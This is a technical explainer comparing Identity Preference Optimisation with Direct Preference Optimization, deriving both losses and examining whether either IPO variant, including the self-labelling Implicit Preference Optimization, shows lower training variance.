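# Implicit Preference Optimisation (IPO) and the claim that it has lower variance than DPO

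## Learning from preference pairs, and the two methods called IPO

Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of answers, one of which a rater has marked as better. It is a variant of Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, with a different loss (the quantity that training reduces). Google DeepMind researchers introduced IPO as a remedy for overfitting in DPO. It is sometimes also said to have lower variance than DPO, or to train more smoothly and converge faster. A second method, Implicit Preference Optimization, has the same initials but keeps DPO's loss unchanged, so a claim about one may not hold for the other.

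### Policies, pairs and labels

A language model takes a prompt x and produces an answer y one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π(y | x).

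Preference training usually starts from a model already fine-tuned on example answers. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref. The trained policy should improve on π_ref without straying far from it.

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The usual notation is y_w for the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l for the other (the loser). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, notes that such relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

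People disagree, so it is natural to study the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer one answer to the other. A dataset normally contains only one label per pair, drawn from that probability. If 80% of raters would choose the first answer, the label still records a plain win for one answer, and one time in five that is the answer most raters would have rejected.

To get from verdicts to something a model can learn, most methods rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a score r(x, y), and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that one answer beats the other:

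P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of about 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of about 4.6 gives 99%. No finite gap gives 100%, which matters a good deal for DPO. In this model, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which raters tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

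### The objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback

Before DPO, the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model, which learns the Bradley–Terry scores from the labelled pairs. They then train the policy to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For each prompt, the policy should maximise

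E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation E runs over answers drawn from the policy π itself.

The second term contains the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the reference policy gives each 50%. The KL divergence is about 0.19 for a policy that gives them 80% and 20%, and about 0.64 for one that gives them 99% and 1%.

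The number τ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. A large τ keeps the policy close to its starting point, while a small one lets it move further away to increase the reward. Many papers write β for the same quantity, including the one by Rafailov and colleagues, who give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

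RLHF works but is cumbersome. Its second stage usually relies on an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which requires developers to run several models at once and generate new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex and often unstable.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO targets the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The trick is to solve the objective on paper first.

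Since the KL divergence is an average over the policy's own answers, the reward and the penalty fit inside a single average, that of r(x, y) − τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy according to the reward:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, a little algebra turns the objective into

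−τ · KL(π ‖ π_opt) + τ log Z(x).

The last term does not depend on π. The first is never positive and is zero only when π and π_opt are the same, so π_opt is the best possible policy. The parameter τ controls how strongly π_opt favours answers with higher rewards. If one answer has a reward 1 higher than another, π_opt multiplies the odds between them by e^(1/τ), which is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

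This solution is not directly usable, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to compute Z(x), and even estimating the sum is expensive. Rafailov and colleagues therefore turned the equation round and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = τ log(π_opt(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).

The awkward term is still there, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the reward of y_l from that of y_w cancels it. What remains is τh, with

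h = log(π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)) − log(π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)),

where the policy in training, π, has taken the place of the unknown optimum. The Bradley–Terry probability that y_w beats y_l is then σ(τh). Training by maximum likelihood means making the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(τh).

DPO averages this over the dataset and minimises it with ordinary gradient descent.

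Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that DPO still learns a reward model. The quantity τ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) acts as a reward for each answer, and researchers call it the implicit reward because no separate network computes it. Lambert also lists prominent models trained with DPO or one of its variants, including Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3.

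Rafailov and colleagues derived the equivalence between DPO and RLHF by assuming that the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved a broader result in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that introduced IPO. They showed that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite set of rewards fits the data best. This condition fails if one answer wins every recorded comparison, because the best-fitting reward for that answer is then infinite.

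### The margin

The margin h measures how much training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the other one, compared with the reference policy. The DPO and IPO losses both depend on a preference pair only through h, so comparing them means comparing two functions of h.

For example, the reference policy might give the preferred answer to a prompt a probability of 10% and the other answer 20%. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) The table compares two possible results of training with the starting point.

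| Policy | Preferred answer | Other answer | Ratio | Margin h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trained policy A | 30% | 15% | 2 | 1.39 |
| Trained policy B | 8% | 4% | 2 | 1.39 |

Training begins with the policy equal to the reference policy, so every pair starts with a margin of zero and a DPO loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Policy A has raised the ratio from one half to two, a fourfold change, so the margin is log 4, or about 1.39. At τ = 1, σ(1.39) is 80%, and the DPO loss for the pair has fallen to 0.22. At τ = 0.1, the loss has fallen only to 0.63. Raising σ(τh) to 80% at τ = 0.1 would take a margin of about 13.9, which is roughly a millionfold change in the odds.

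The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so small changes per token add up to large margins. To reach a million with two answers of 100 tokens each, it is enough to raise the probability of every token in the preferred answer by about 7% and lower that of every token in the other by about as much. This is one reason why the behaviour of a loss at large h matters in practice.

Policy B has the same margin as policy A, although it has made both answers less likely than they were at the start. Both losses have the same value for the two policies, so the margin alone does not show whether a policy has made both answers less likely. Lambert describes DPO runs in which the probability of the preferred answer falls and that of the rejected answer falls further. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises the same objection to IPO,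 which keeps the ratio between the two answers near its reference value but does not keep the probability of each answer near its own.

Terms vary between papers. For example, *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) defines the implicit reward margin as βh, and the variable for h is called "logits" in the DPO code that Lambert reprints. Comparing margins from different papers requires checking whether they include the factor τ or β.

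### Two methods with the same initials

Azar and colleagues presented IPO in 2024 at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, though the work was already circulating in 2023. They defined a general objective that applies a function Ψ to the probability that one answer beats another. IPO is named for the case where Ψ is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. The name is written "Identity-PO" in the paper and spelled out as Identity Preference Optimization on Google DeepMind's web page for the work, *Understanding Learning from Human Preferences* (2024).

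Other papers vary the name, but the versions below all include the word "identity". *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses "identity policy optimisation", and *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* uses "Ψ-PO with identity mapping". More recent papers, including *Margin Adaptive DPO* and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), use Identity Preference Optimization.

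Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) later introduced Implicit Preference Optimization in *IPO*, which they presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Vienna. Their subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Preference Classifier", plays on the DPO paper's, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". They do not cite Azar and colleagues, so the shared initials look like a coincidence.

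Identity Preference Optimisation replaces DPO's loss, −log σ(τh), with a squared error that pulls the margin of every pair towards one fixed value. In Implicit Preference Optimisation, the model judges its own answers to create the preference labels, and is then trained on them with ordinary DPO.

This difference determines which of the two methods a claim about variance or convergence can refer to. The shape of the loss affects how strongly a pair updates the model at a given margin, how much that update varies from pair to pair, and how quickly gradient descent converges. Garg and colleagues kept DPO's loss. Their labels may well be noisier or cleaner than human ones, which would affect training, but comparing their method with DPO only compares DPO on two sets of labels, so it cannot show that one loss is steadier than another.

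The names could easily get mixed up because "implicit" is a common word in writing about DPO, where the reward is implicit. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also lists the regularisation in Azar and colleagues' method as "Implicit + margin". However, no paper has turned up that both calls that method "implicit" and measures a lower variance for it than for DPO. Below, "IPO" means Identity Preference Optimisation, and Garg and colleagues' method appears under its full name.

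## The method published as Implicit Preference Optimization

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but a person or a model still has to judge which answer in each pair is better. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. In Implicit Preference Optimization, Garg and colleagues get the labels from the model they are about to train.

### How a model labels its own answers

The method needs only a set of prompts. For each prompt, the model generates four answers, which differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The researchers then give each answer back to the model along with the prompt and ask whether the answer is suitable. For code, they ask whether it is correct, works and does what the prompt required. For chat, they ask whether it is helpful, accurate and appropriate. The instruction always ends with a request for a plain "Yes" or "No".

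The model does not have to write out a reply. Before producing any token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the researchers can read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly. They turn these into a score:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

The division matters because the model also gives some probability to other openings, such as "The" or "Sure". Suppose it gives "Yes" 30% and "No" 10% for one answer, and 40% each for another. The second answer has the higher raw probability of "Yes", but the first scores higher, 0.75 against 0.5. Below, P(Yes) means this normalised score.

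Garg and colleagues illustrate the scoring with two programs for computing Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. One program is correct, and the other has an extra line that returns 2 for the second number instead of 1. This error affects every later number, so the tenth comes out as 89 instead of 55. P(Yes) was 0.67 for the correct program and 0.35 for the faulty one.

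Of the four answers to a prompt, the one with the highest P(Yes) becomes the preferred answer and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected answer. The researchers discard the other two and train the model on the preferred-rejected pairs with ordinary DPO, setting β (written τ here) to 0.1.

Garg and colleagues argue that P(Yes) is useful because it gives the magnitude of a preference as well as its direction. However, the method uses the magnitude only to choose the pair. The DPO loss does not include it, so a pair with scores of 0.67 and 0.35 counts as much as one with scores of 0.51 and 0.50.

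### How accurate the labels are

Garg and colleagues tested the labels on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They counted a label as correct only if P(Yes) was strictly higher for the better answer, so guessing would score about 50%.

The IPO paper compared P(Yes) with the scoring method from self-rewarding language models, introduced by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues in 2024. A self-rewarding model also judges its own answers, but by writing out a score of up to 5. The open model Mistral-7B-Instruct labelled 78.05% of the pairs correctly with P(Yes) and only 17.43% with the written scores.

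A judge can do much worse than a coin flip mainly because of ties. Garg and colleagues note that the written scores are often the same for both answers, and their accuracy measure counts a tie as an error. A judge that gave every answer a 4 would score zero. Mistral-7B-Instruct came close, with 1.6% on code.

Garg and colleagues do not report how many ties there were, but it is possible to calculate the most that ties could explain. A common rule on RewardBench gives half a point for a tie. If every pair that Mistral-7B-Instruct failed to label correctly was a tie, the total for its written scores would be 17.43 points plus half of the remaining 82.57, or about 58.7. The table shows the same calculation for three other models.

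| Model | P(Yes) | Written scores, ties count as errors | Written scores, highest possible with half credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 78.05 | 17.43 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.92 | 35.32 | 67.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.71 | 49.82 | 74.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | 59.86 | 18.18 | 59.1 |

Even on this generous assumption, P(Yes) stays ahead for all eight models, but for five of them the guaranteed lead is less than four points. The real lead is probably larger, since some of the failures must have been genuine mistakes.

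Other studies also suggest that ties account for much of the gap. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared 1–5 ratings from twelve judge models with GPT-4's preferences. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the answer GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so about 42% of pairs were ties.

Girrbach and colleagues compared a yes/no score similar to Garg and colleagues' with 1–10 ratings, this time breaking ties at random. On RewardBench, the yes/no score did better for Qwen3 14B (87% against 82%) and Phi-4 (87% against 83%), but worse for Llama 3.3 70B (82% against 84%) and Selene-1 70B (85% against 88%). These models are larger than those Garg and colleagues used, so P(Yes) may still have a real advantage for small models.

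That advantage may have little to do with asking a yes/no question. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had a later version of Mistral-7B-Instruct rate answers from 1 to 9. Taking the most likely rating gave 62.7% accuracy on RewardBench, with half credit for ties. Averaging all nine ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gave 72.1%. Both methods used the same prompt and model, so the improvement came entirely from using the probabilities that a written score discards.

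The 78% figure may also overstate how well Mistral-7B-Instruct labels answers in general. Garg and colleagues chose their question wordings by testing candidates on 50 examples from each RewardBench category, which gives P(Yes) some advantage on that benchmark. The wording makes a large difference. When they deliberately used questions meant for other categories, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 77.71% to 58.41%, and its accuracy on mathematics fell from 56.24% to 21.48%.

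Results are much weaker on a second benchmark, RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and differences in style. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 54% on chat and 52% on both code and mathematics, which is hardly better than guessing. It had scored 96% on RewardBench's mathematics questions. A model that can check mathematical reasoning should not drop that far, so the 96% probably reflects a superficial difference between RewardBench's good and bad answers.

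### Training on the labels

Garg and colleagues tested the full method on 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model that they had first fine-tuned on example answers. For comparison, they trained each model on labels from its own written scores and on labels from Skywork-Llama-8B, a separate reward model.

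They evaluated the results on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. BBH tests difficult reasoning, ARC-Easy covers school science, MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The AlpacaEval score is how often GPT-4o-mini picks the model's answer over one from an older OpenAI model. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

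| Source of labels | BBH | ARC-Easy | AlpacaEval | MMLU | IFEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (starting model) | 29.80 | 80.40 | 68.00 | 35.80 | 40.05 | 50.81 |
| Written scores | 31.20 | 77.00 | 69.60 | 33.00 | 29.31 | 48.02 |
| Reward model | 30.20 | 85.20 | 77.40 | 41.00 | 31.69 | 53.10 |
| P(Yes) | 34.60 | 82.20 | 78.20 | 37.60 | 39.19 | 54.35 |

The starting model's average here is 50.81, the mean of its five scores, but both the ACL paper and Garg and colleagues' earlier preprint give it as 53.50. If those scores are correct, training on P(Yes) labels improved the average by about 3.5 points, not the 0.85 implied by the published figure. More than half of that improvement comes from AlpacaEval, where another language model decides which answer is better.

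The P(Yes) labels also did 1.25 points better than the reward model's, but this difference is too small to mean much. With 500 questions per benchmark, the choice of questions alone gives the difference between two averages a standard error of roughly 1.3 points, if the two sets of results are independent. The 6.3-point lead over written scores is harder to attribute to the choice of questions.

For Llama 3.2 1B, reward-model labels did better than P(Yes) labels instead. The average rose from 7.83 before preference training to 14.93 with reward-model labels and 13.17 with P(Yes) labels, while written scores lowered it to 5.92. Most of the improvement was on ARC-Easy. On MMLU, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, no version of the model scored above 6%, so it was probably failing to give usable answers. Garg and colleagues describe their method as comparable to using a reward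 model, which seems fair for Mistral-7B-Instruct but slightly overstated for Llama.

### What the results imply about variance

Because the method uses DPO's loss, these experiments can only compare sets of labels. Garg and colleagues did not include a model trained on human labels, which would be the natural comparison for testing whether labels the model generates itself lead to steadier training.

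Garg and colleagues also did not measure variance. They ran each evaluation once, with the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) set to 42. Estimating how much results vary between runs would require running each method several times with different seeds. They list the single run among their limitations and make no claim about variance. No later paper appears to have repeated their training with more seeds.

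P(Yes) does remove one source of randomness. It involves no sampling, so the same answer to the same question gets the same score each time. When a model writes out a score, it normally samples it, so the score can change between attempts. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten ratings for each answer and found that even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time, while for some models the figure was 40–50%.

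This makes the labels more repeatable than those of a self-rewarding model, but not necessarily more accurate. For example, a model that scores long answers too highly will do so every time. The four answers are still sampled at random, so a second run of the whole procedure would produce different pairs.

### How labelling errors enter training

If P(Yes) is higher for the worse of two answers, DPO raises the odds of that answer over the better one, since the loss treats correct and incorrect labels the same way. Human raters also make mistakes, but many of these are unrelated to the model. When the model judges its own answers, the ones it wrongly scores higher may be the kind it already tends to write, and training then reinforces that tendency.

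Nobody has measured what share of the pairs in Garg and colleagues' training data were mislabelled. It could be higher than the 22% error rate on RewardBench, since four answers from one model are often similar in quality. Pairing the answers with the highest and lowest of the four scores should avoid some of the closest comparisons, but it also favours answers whose scores are extreme because the model misjudged them.

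In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem for self-rewarding models that go through several rounds of labelling and training. They argue that the main fault is overconfidence, because the method records a definite winner even when two answers are about equally good. The newly trained model then labels the next round, so errors can build up. They suspect that accumulated bias explains an earlier experimental finding that the gains for models with around seven billion parameters may shrink after a few rounds.

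Their remedy is to rank the answers again with the model from the previous round. If the two rankings differ, the method softens the labels by giving some weight to the DPO loss with the preference reversed. They report that this improves alignment. The remedy would not work for Implicit Preference Optimization as published, which has only one round and so no earlier model.

A single round does allow another kind of check, because a model trained with DPO can judge a pair in two ways, by answering questions about quality or through the implicit reward that DPO trained. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) shows that these two judgments can disagree about the same pair, which suggests that at least some of the labels are unreliable. Its method, which trains the model to make the two judgments agree and runs DPO only on pairs where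 they do, outperformed the baselines. The same check could be run on P(Yes) labels.

More recent work disagrees on whether extra rounds help. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that label errors can accumulate when developers repeat DPO and update the reference policy each time. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single self-rewarding update can fail with substantial probability if the starting model is weak enough, and that further rounds reduce the dependence on the starting model. Garg and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very weak starting model, only one update. It still improved, but by less than it did with labels from the reward model.

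## How Identity Preference Optimisation changes the DPO objective

Azar and colleagues developed Identity Preference Optimisation to correct a fault in DPO, whose penalty for moving away from the reference policy stops working when one answer wins every recorded comparison.

### When one answer always wins

If every rater prefers answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite gap between the two answers' scores. DPO's optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A over B by e^(gap/τ). This factor is then infinite, so the optimal policy never produces B, no matter how large τ is or how often the reference policy produces B.

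For a pair in which response A always wins, DPO minimises −log σ(τh), which keeps falling as the margin h grows. Changing τ stretches or compresses this curve but doesn't give it a minimum.

A pair usually has only one label, so the data is often unanimous even where raters might disagree. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that some public datasets have only two answers and one label for each prompt. On such data, the policy that minimises the DPO loss does not depend on the reference policy.

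Strong preferences cause a milder version of the problem. The score gap in the Bradley–Terry model equals the log-odds of winning, log(p/(1 − p)), which rises steeply as p approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds about 2.3 to the gap, as much as going from 50% to 91%. Azar and colleagues suggest that it may be undesirable to reward a tiny gain near 100% as much as a large one near 50%.

RLHF fits the same scores, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that the separate reward model reduces the problem in practice, because a real reward model underfits such data and never reaches infinite scores. For example, if training leaves a score gap of 4.6 between A and B, A has a 99% chance of winning. The best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by about 99 with τ = 1, but by only about 1.6 with τ = 10, so the penalty still works. DPO has no separate reward model,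 so it loses this accidental protection. The explanation is plausible, but Azar and colleagues support it by citing earlier practice and did not measure the effect.

Models trained with DPO still resemble their reference policies. Hu and colleagues attribute this to limits the theory leaves out, such as early stopping. The overfitting argument therefore describes the policy that DPO training approaches if it continues long enough, and a short run may never reach it. Azar and colleagues accept early stopping as a partial remedy, but they wanted an objective whose best policy stays near the reference policy even when the labels are unanimous.

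### A general objective for preferences

They began by writing down a family of objectives that covers both RLHF and DPO. The formulas below leave out the prompt x, since the same steps apply to each prompt separately. The policy should maximise

E[Ψ(p(y beats y′))] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is an answer from the policy π, and y′ is a rival answer from a fixed distribution μ, which represents the process that produced the dataset's answers. The probability p(y beats y′) is the share of raters who would prefer y. The function Ψ (psi) converts that probability into a reward and can be any function that never decreases as the probability rises.

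If Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the objective has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Under that model, the log-odds of y being preferred to y′ are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant that does not depend on y, and subtracting a constant from every reward does not change which policy is best.

Azar and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the combination of log-odds that have no upper limit and the lack of a reward model. A function with an upper limit would keep the penalty effective even when preferences are unanimous, so they chose the simplest one, the identity function Ψ(p) = p.

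With this choice, the reward for an answer is its average chance of beating an answer from μ:

W(y) = E[p(y beats y′)], with y′ drawn from μ.

Hu and colleagues describe IPO's objective as the ordinary RLHF objective with the answer's win rate as the reward. Raising that win rate against one rival from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the reward from that comparison, while raising it from 50% to 91% adds 0.41.

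With the identity function, a single preference label also gives an unbiased estimate of the quantity in the objective. The label is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p. No formula applied to a single label has an average equal to a nonlinear function of p, such as the log-odds.

The best policy for this objective has the same form as the one for RLHF:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/τ) / Z,

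where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can multiply the odds between two answers by at most e^(1/τ). That limit is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 1.1 at τ = 10. A large τ now keeps the policy close to the reference policy whatever the preferences are.

### From the optimum to a squared error

Developers could optimise this objective by training a model to predict win rates and then using reinforcement learning. That would bring back the two compute-intensive stages that DPO removed, so Azar and colleagues looked for a loss that can be computed directly from preference pairs.

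As in the derivation of DPO, they compared two answers to the same prompt, which cancels Z. For the optimal policy, this gives

h(y, y′) = (W(y) − W(y′)) / τ,

where h(y, y′) is the margin of y over y′. The same step for DPO gives h(y, y′) = (r(y) − r(y′))/τ.

Like DPO, IPO describes the optimal policy through log-ratios against the reference policy, but it changes the quantity that the margin should match. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO fits the scaled margin τh to the log-odds that one answer beats the other, whereas IPO fits it to the difference between their win rates.

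This also changes what the method has to assume about preferences. The margins among any three answers must satisfy

h(A, B) + h(B, C) + h(C, A) = 0,

because each margin is a difference between two log-ratios and everything cancels. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the log-odds of real preferences satisfy this condition only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. The model then requires A to beat C about 94% of the time. If the true figure is 85%, no policy can match all three log-odds, even though the raters' ranking is perfectly consistent. A larger language model would not help.

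Differences between win rates satisfy the condition whatever the raters prefer, so some policy can match all of them. In this sense IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives this as IPO's motivation.

One drawback of win rates is that an answer can have a higher average than another answer that usually beats it. For example, A might beat both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. If μ produces the three answers equally often, and each has a 50% chance against itself, the win rate is 57% for A and 63% for B. IPO then favours B over A, although most raters prefer A to B. DPO would also rank B above A if the data compared every pair equally often, so this drawback is not a reason to prefer DPO.

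To turn the equations for h into a loss, Azar and colleagues squared the difference between the two sides and averaged it over pairs of answers from μ:

E[(h(y, y′) − (W(y) − W(y′))/τ)²].

The optimal policy satisfies every equation exactly, so its loss is zero.

### Replacing win rates with labels

Nobody knows the win rates in this formula. The dataset contains only labels, which can be written as b = 1 if the rater preferred y and b = 0 if the rater preferred y′. Azar and colleagues replaced the difference between the win rates with the label:

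E[(h(y, y′) − b/τ)²].

This seems wrong at first, because the two losses have different targets for almost every pair. In the example where A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 94% of the time, with all three answers equally common, the labels for A against B average 0.8, but the difference between the win rates of A and B is only about 0.25.

Their Proposition 3 proves that the two losses nevertheless differ only by a constant when averaged over all pairs, so the same policy minimises both. The proof relies on writing the margin as h(y, y′) = a(y) − a(y′), where a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) depends on a single answer. Expanding either square gives a term in h², which is the same in both losses, and a term without h, which the policy cannot affect. The remaining term is proportional to the product of h and the target, so the proof only has to show that the average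 of this product is the same in both losses.

1. With labels, the product is a(y)b − a(y′)b. For a fixed y, the label averages W(y) over all rivals. For a fixed y′, it averages 1 − W(y′). Since y and y′ come from the same distribution, the two parts combine into the average of a(y)(2W(y) − 1).
2. With win rates, the product is (a(y) − a(y′))(W(y) − W(y′)). The average win rate of μ against itself is one half, because every win for one answer is a loss for another. Multiplying out the brackets and using the independence of y and y′ again gives the average of a(y)(2W(y) − 1).

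The two averages are equal, so a developer can minimise the original loss without estimating a win rate. Hu and colleagues note that this result depends on using the win rate as the reward and does not generally hold for other rewards.

One more step leads to the loss that developers use. Each labelled pair supplies two data points, since the preferred answer beats the other (b = 1) and the other loses to it (b = 0). If h is the margin of the preferred answer, the average of the two squared errors is

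½[(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant. The IPO loss for one pair is therefore

(h − 1/(2τ))².

The target margin is 1/(2τ), halfway between the targets for the two orderings of the pair. Using both orderings also reduces the variance of the loss, according to Azar and colleagues. Their published formula multiplies the loss by τ, which does not change the policy that minimises it.

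*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as a regression in which the log-odds of the preferred answer should exceed their value under the reference policy by exactly 1/(2τ). This target margin is 0.5 at τ = 1 and 5 at τ = 0.1. If a pair's margin is already 1.39, IPO with τ = 1 lowers it toward 0.5, whereas DPO would raise it further.

In DPO, σ(τh) is the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO is equivalent to training with soft labels. DPO pushes this probability towards 100%, while IPO fits it to σ(1/2), about 62%, for every pair and every value of τ.

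The code for *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* uses a third form, which comes from multiplying the loss by τ, expanding the square and dropping constants:

−log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) + τh².

The first term always rewards higher odds for the preferred answer. The second penalises any departure from the reference odds, in proportion to the square of the margin. The two terms balance at h = 1/(2τ). The DPO loss has no term that grows as the preferred answer's margin rises, so it has no such balance point for a pair with a single label.

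### The two-answer case

The effect is easiest to see with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely under both μ and the reference policy. Suppose every rater prefers A. A rival from μ is B half the time, in which case A always wins, and A itself half the time, which counts as a 50% chance. The win rate of A is therefore 75%, and the win rate of B is 25%. The difference is one half, so the optimal margin is 1/(2τ) and the optimal probability of A is

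σ(1/(2τ)).

DPO gives A a probability of 100% at every τ, while IPO gives it about 99% at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10.

For any share p of raters who prefer A, the same calculation gives an optimal margin of (p − ½)/τ for IPO and log(p/(1 − p))/τ for DPO. The table shows the resulting probability of A.

| Raters who prefer A | IPO, τ = 1 | DPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 | DPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
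| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 80% | 57.4% | 80.0% | 50.7% | 53.5% |
| 99% | 62.0% | 99.0% | 51.2% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |

At τ = 10, DPO also stays close to the reference policy as long as some raters prefer B. If the last 1% of raters switch to A, DPO's optimal probability of A jumps from 61% to 100%, while IPO's barely changes.

The table also shows that IPO changes the policy much less than DPO at the same τ, even when preferences are far from unanimous. At τ = 1 and p = 80%, DPO raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%, exactly matching the raters' preferences, while IPO raises it only to 57%. A fair comparison therefore can't simply use the same τ for both methods.

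A single label does not show whether 80% or 100% of raters prefer A. In both cases, a label in favour of A gives IPO a target margin of 1/(2τ). With many labels for the same pair, the opposing targets average out. If 80% of labels favour A, the best margin is 0.8 · 1/(2τ) − 0.2 · 1/(2τ) = 0.3/τ, as the formula above gives. With only one label, IPO still treats the preference as certain, but this moves the margin by a limited amount.

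Hu and colleagues generalise this comparison by proving that IPO's optimum approaches a policy that always gives the best answer as τ falls towards zero, and approaches the reference policy as τ grows. DPO has the same two limits only if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Neither method can approach a policy that would preserve some variety by producing answers in proportion to their Bradley–Terry strength. Small simulations by Azar and colleagues show the same contrast between DPO and IPO when the labels are unanimous.

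### What the derivation assumes

IPO drops the Bradley–Terry assumption about preferences but adds one about how the pairs were collected. Proposition 3 requires both answers in each pair to come independently from the same distribution μ. The answers can come from several language models if the collectors choose a model at random for each answer separately, but the assumption fails if they always pair an answer from a strong model with one from a weak model.

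Proposition 3 also does not apply if developers select the pairs by quality, as Garg and colleagues do in Implicit Preference Optimisation. Developers could still train on those pairs with the Identity Preference Optimisation loss.

In the earlier example of three answers with preferences of 80%, 80% and 94%, the dataset might compare A with B and B with C but never A with C. The IPO loss would then set the margin of A over B at 0.30/τ, as if those were the only two answers, whereas the difference between their win rates would give 0.25/τ. The resulting policy still ranks the answers sensibly, but it no longer maximises the win rate minus the penalty.

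DPO is less sensitive to this problem if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The log-odds for A against B then don't depend on the other comparisons in the dataset, so DPO's optimal margin for that pair remains 1.39/τ. The safer assumption depends on the dataset. Developers often know how they collected their pairs, but they need many labels for the same pairs to check the Bradley–Terry model.

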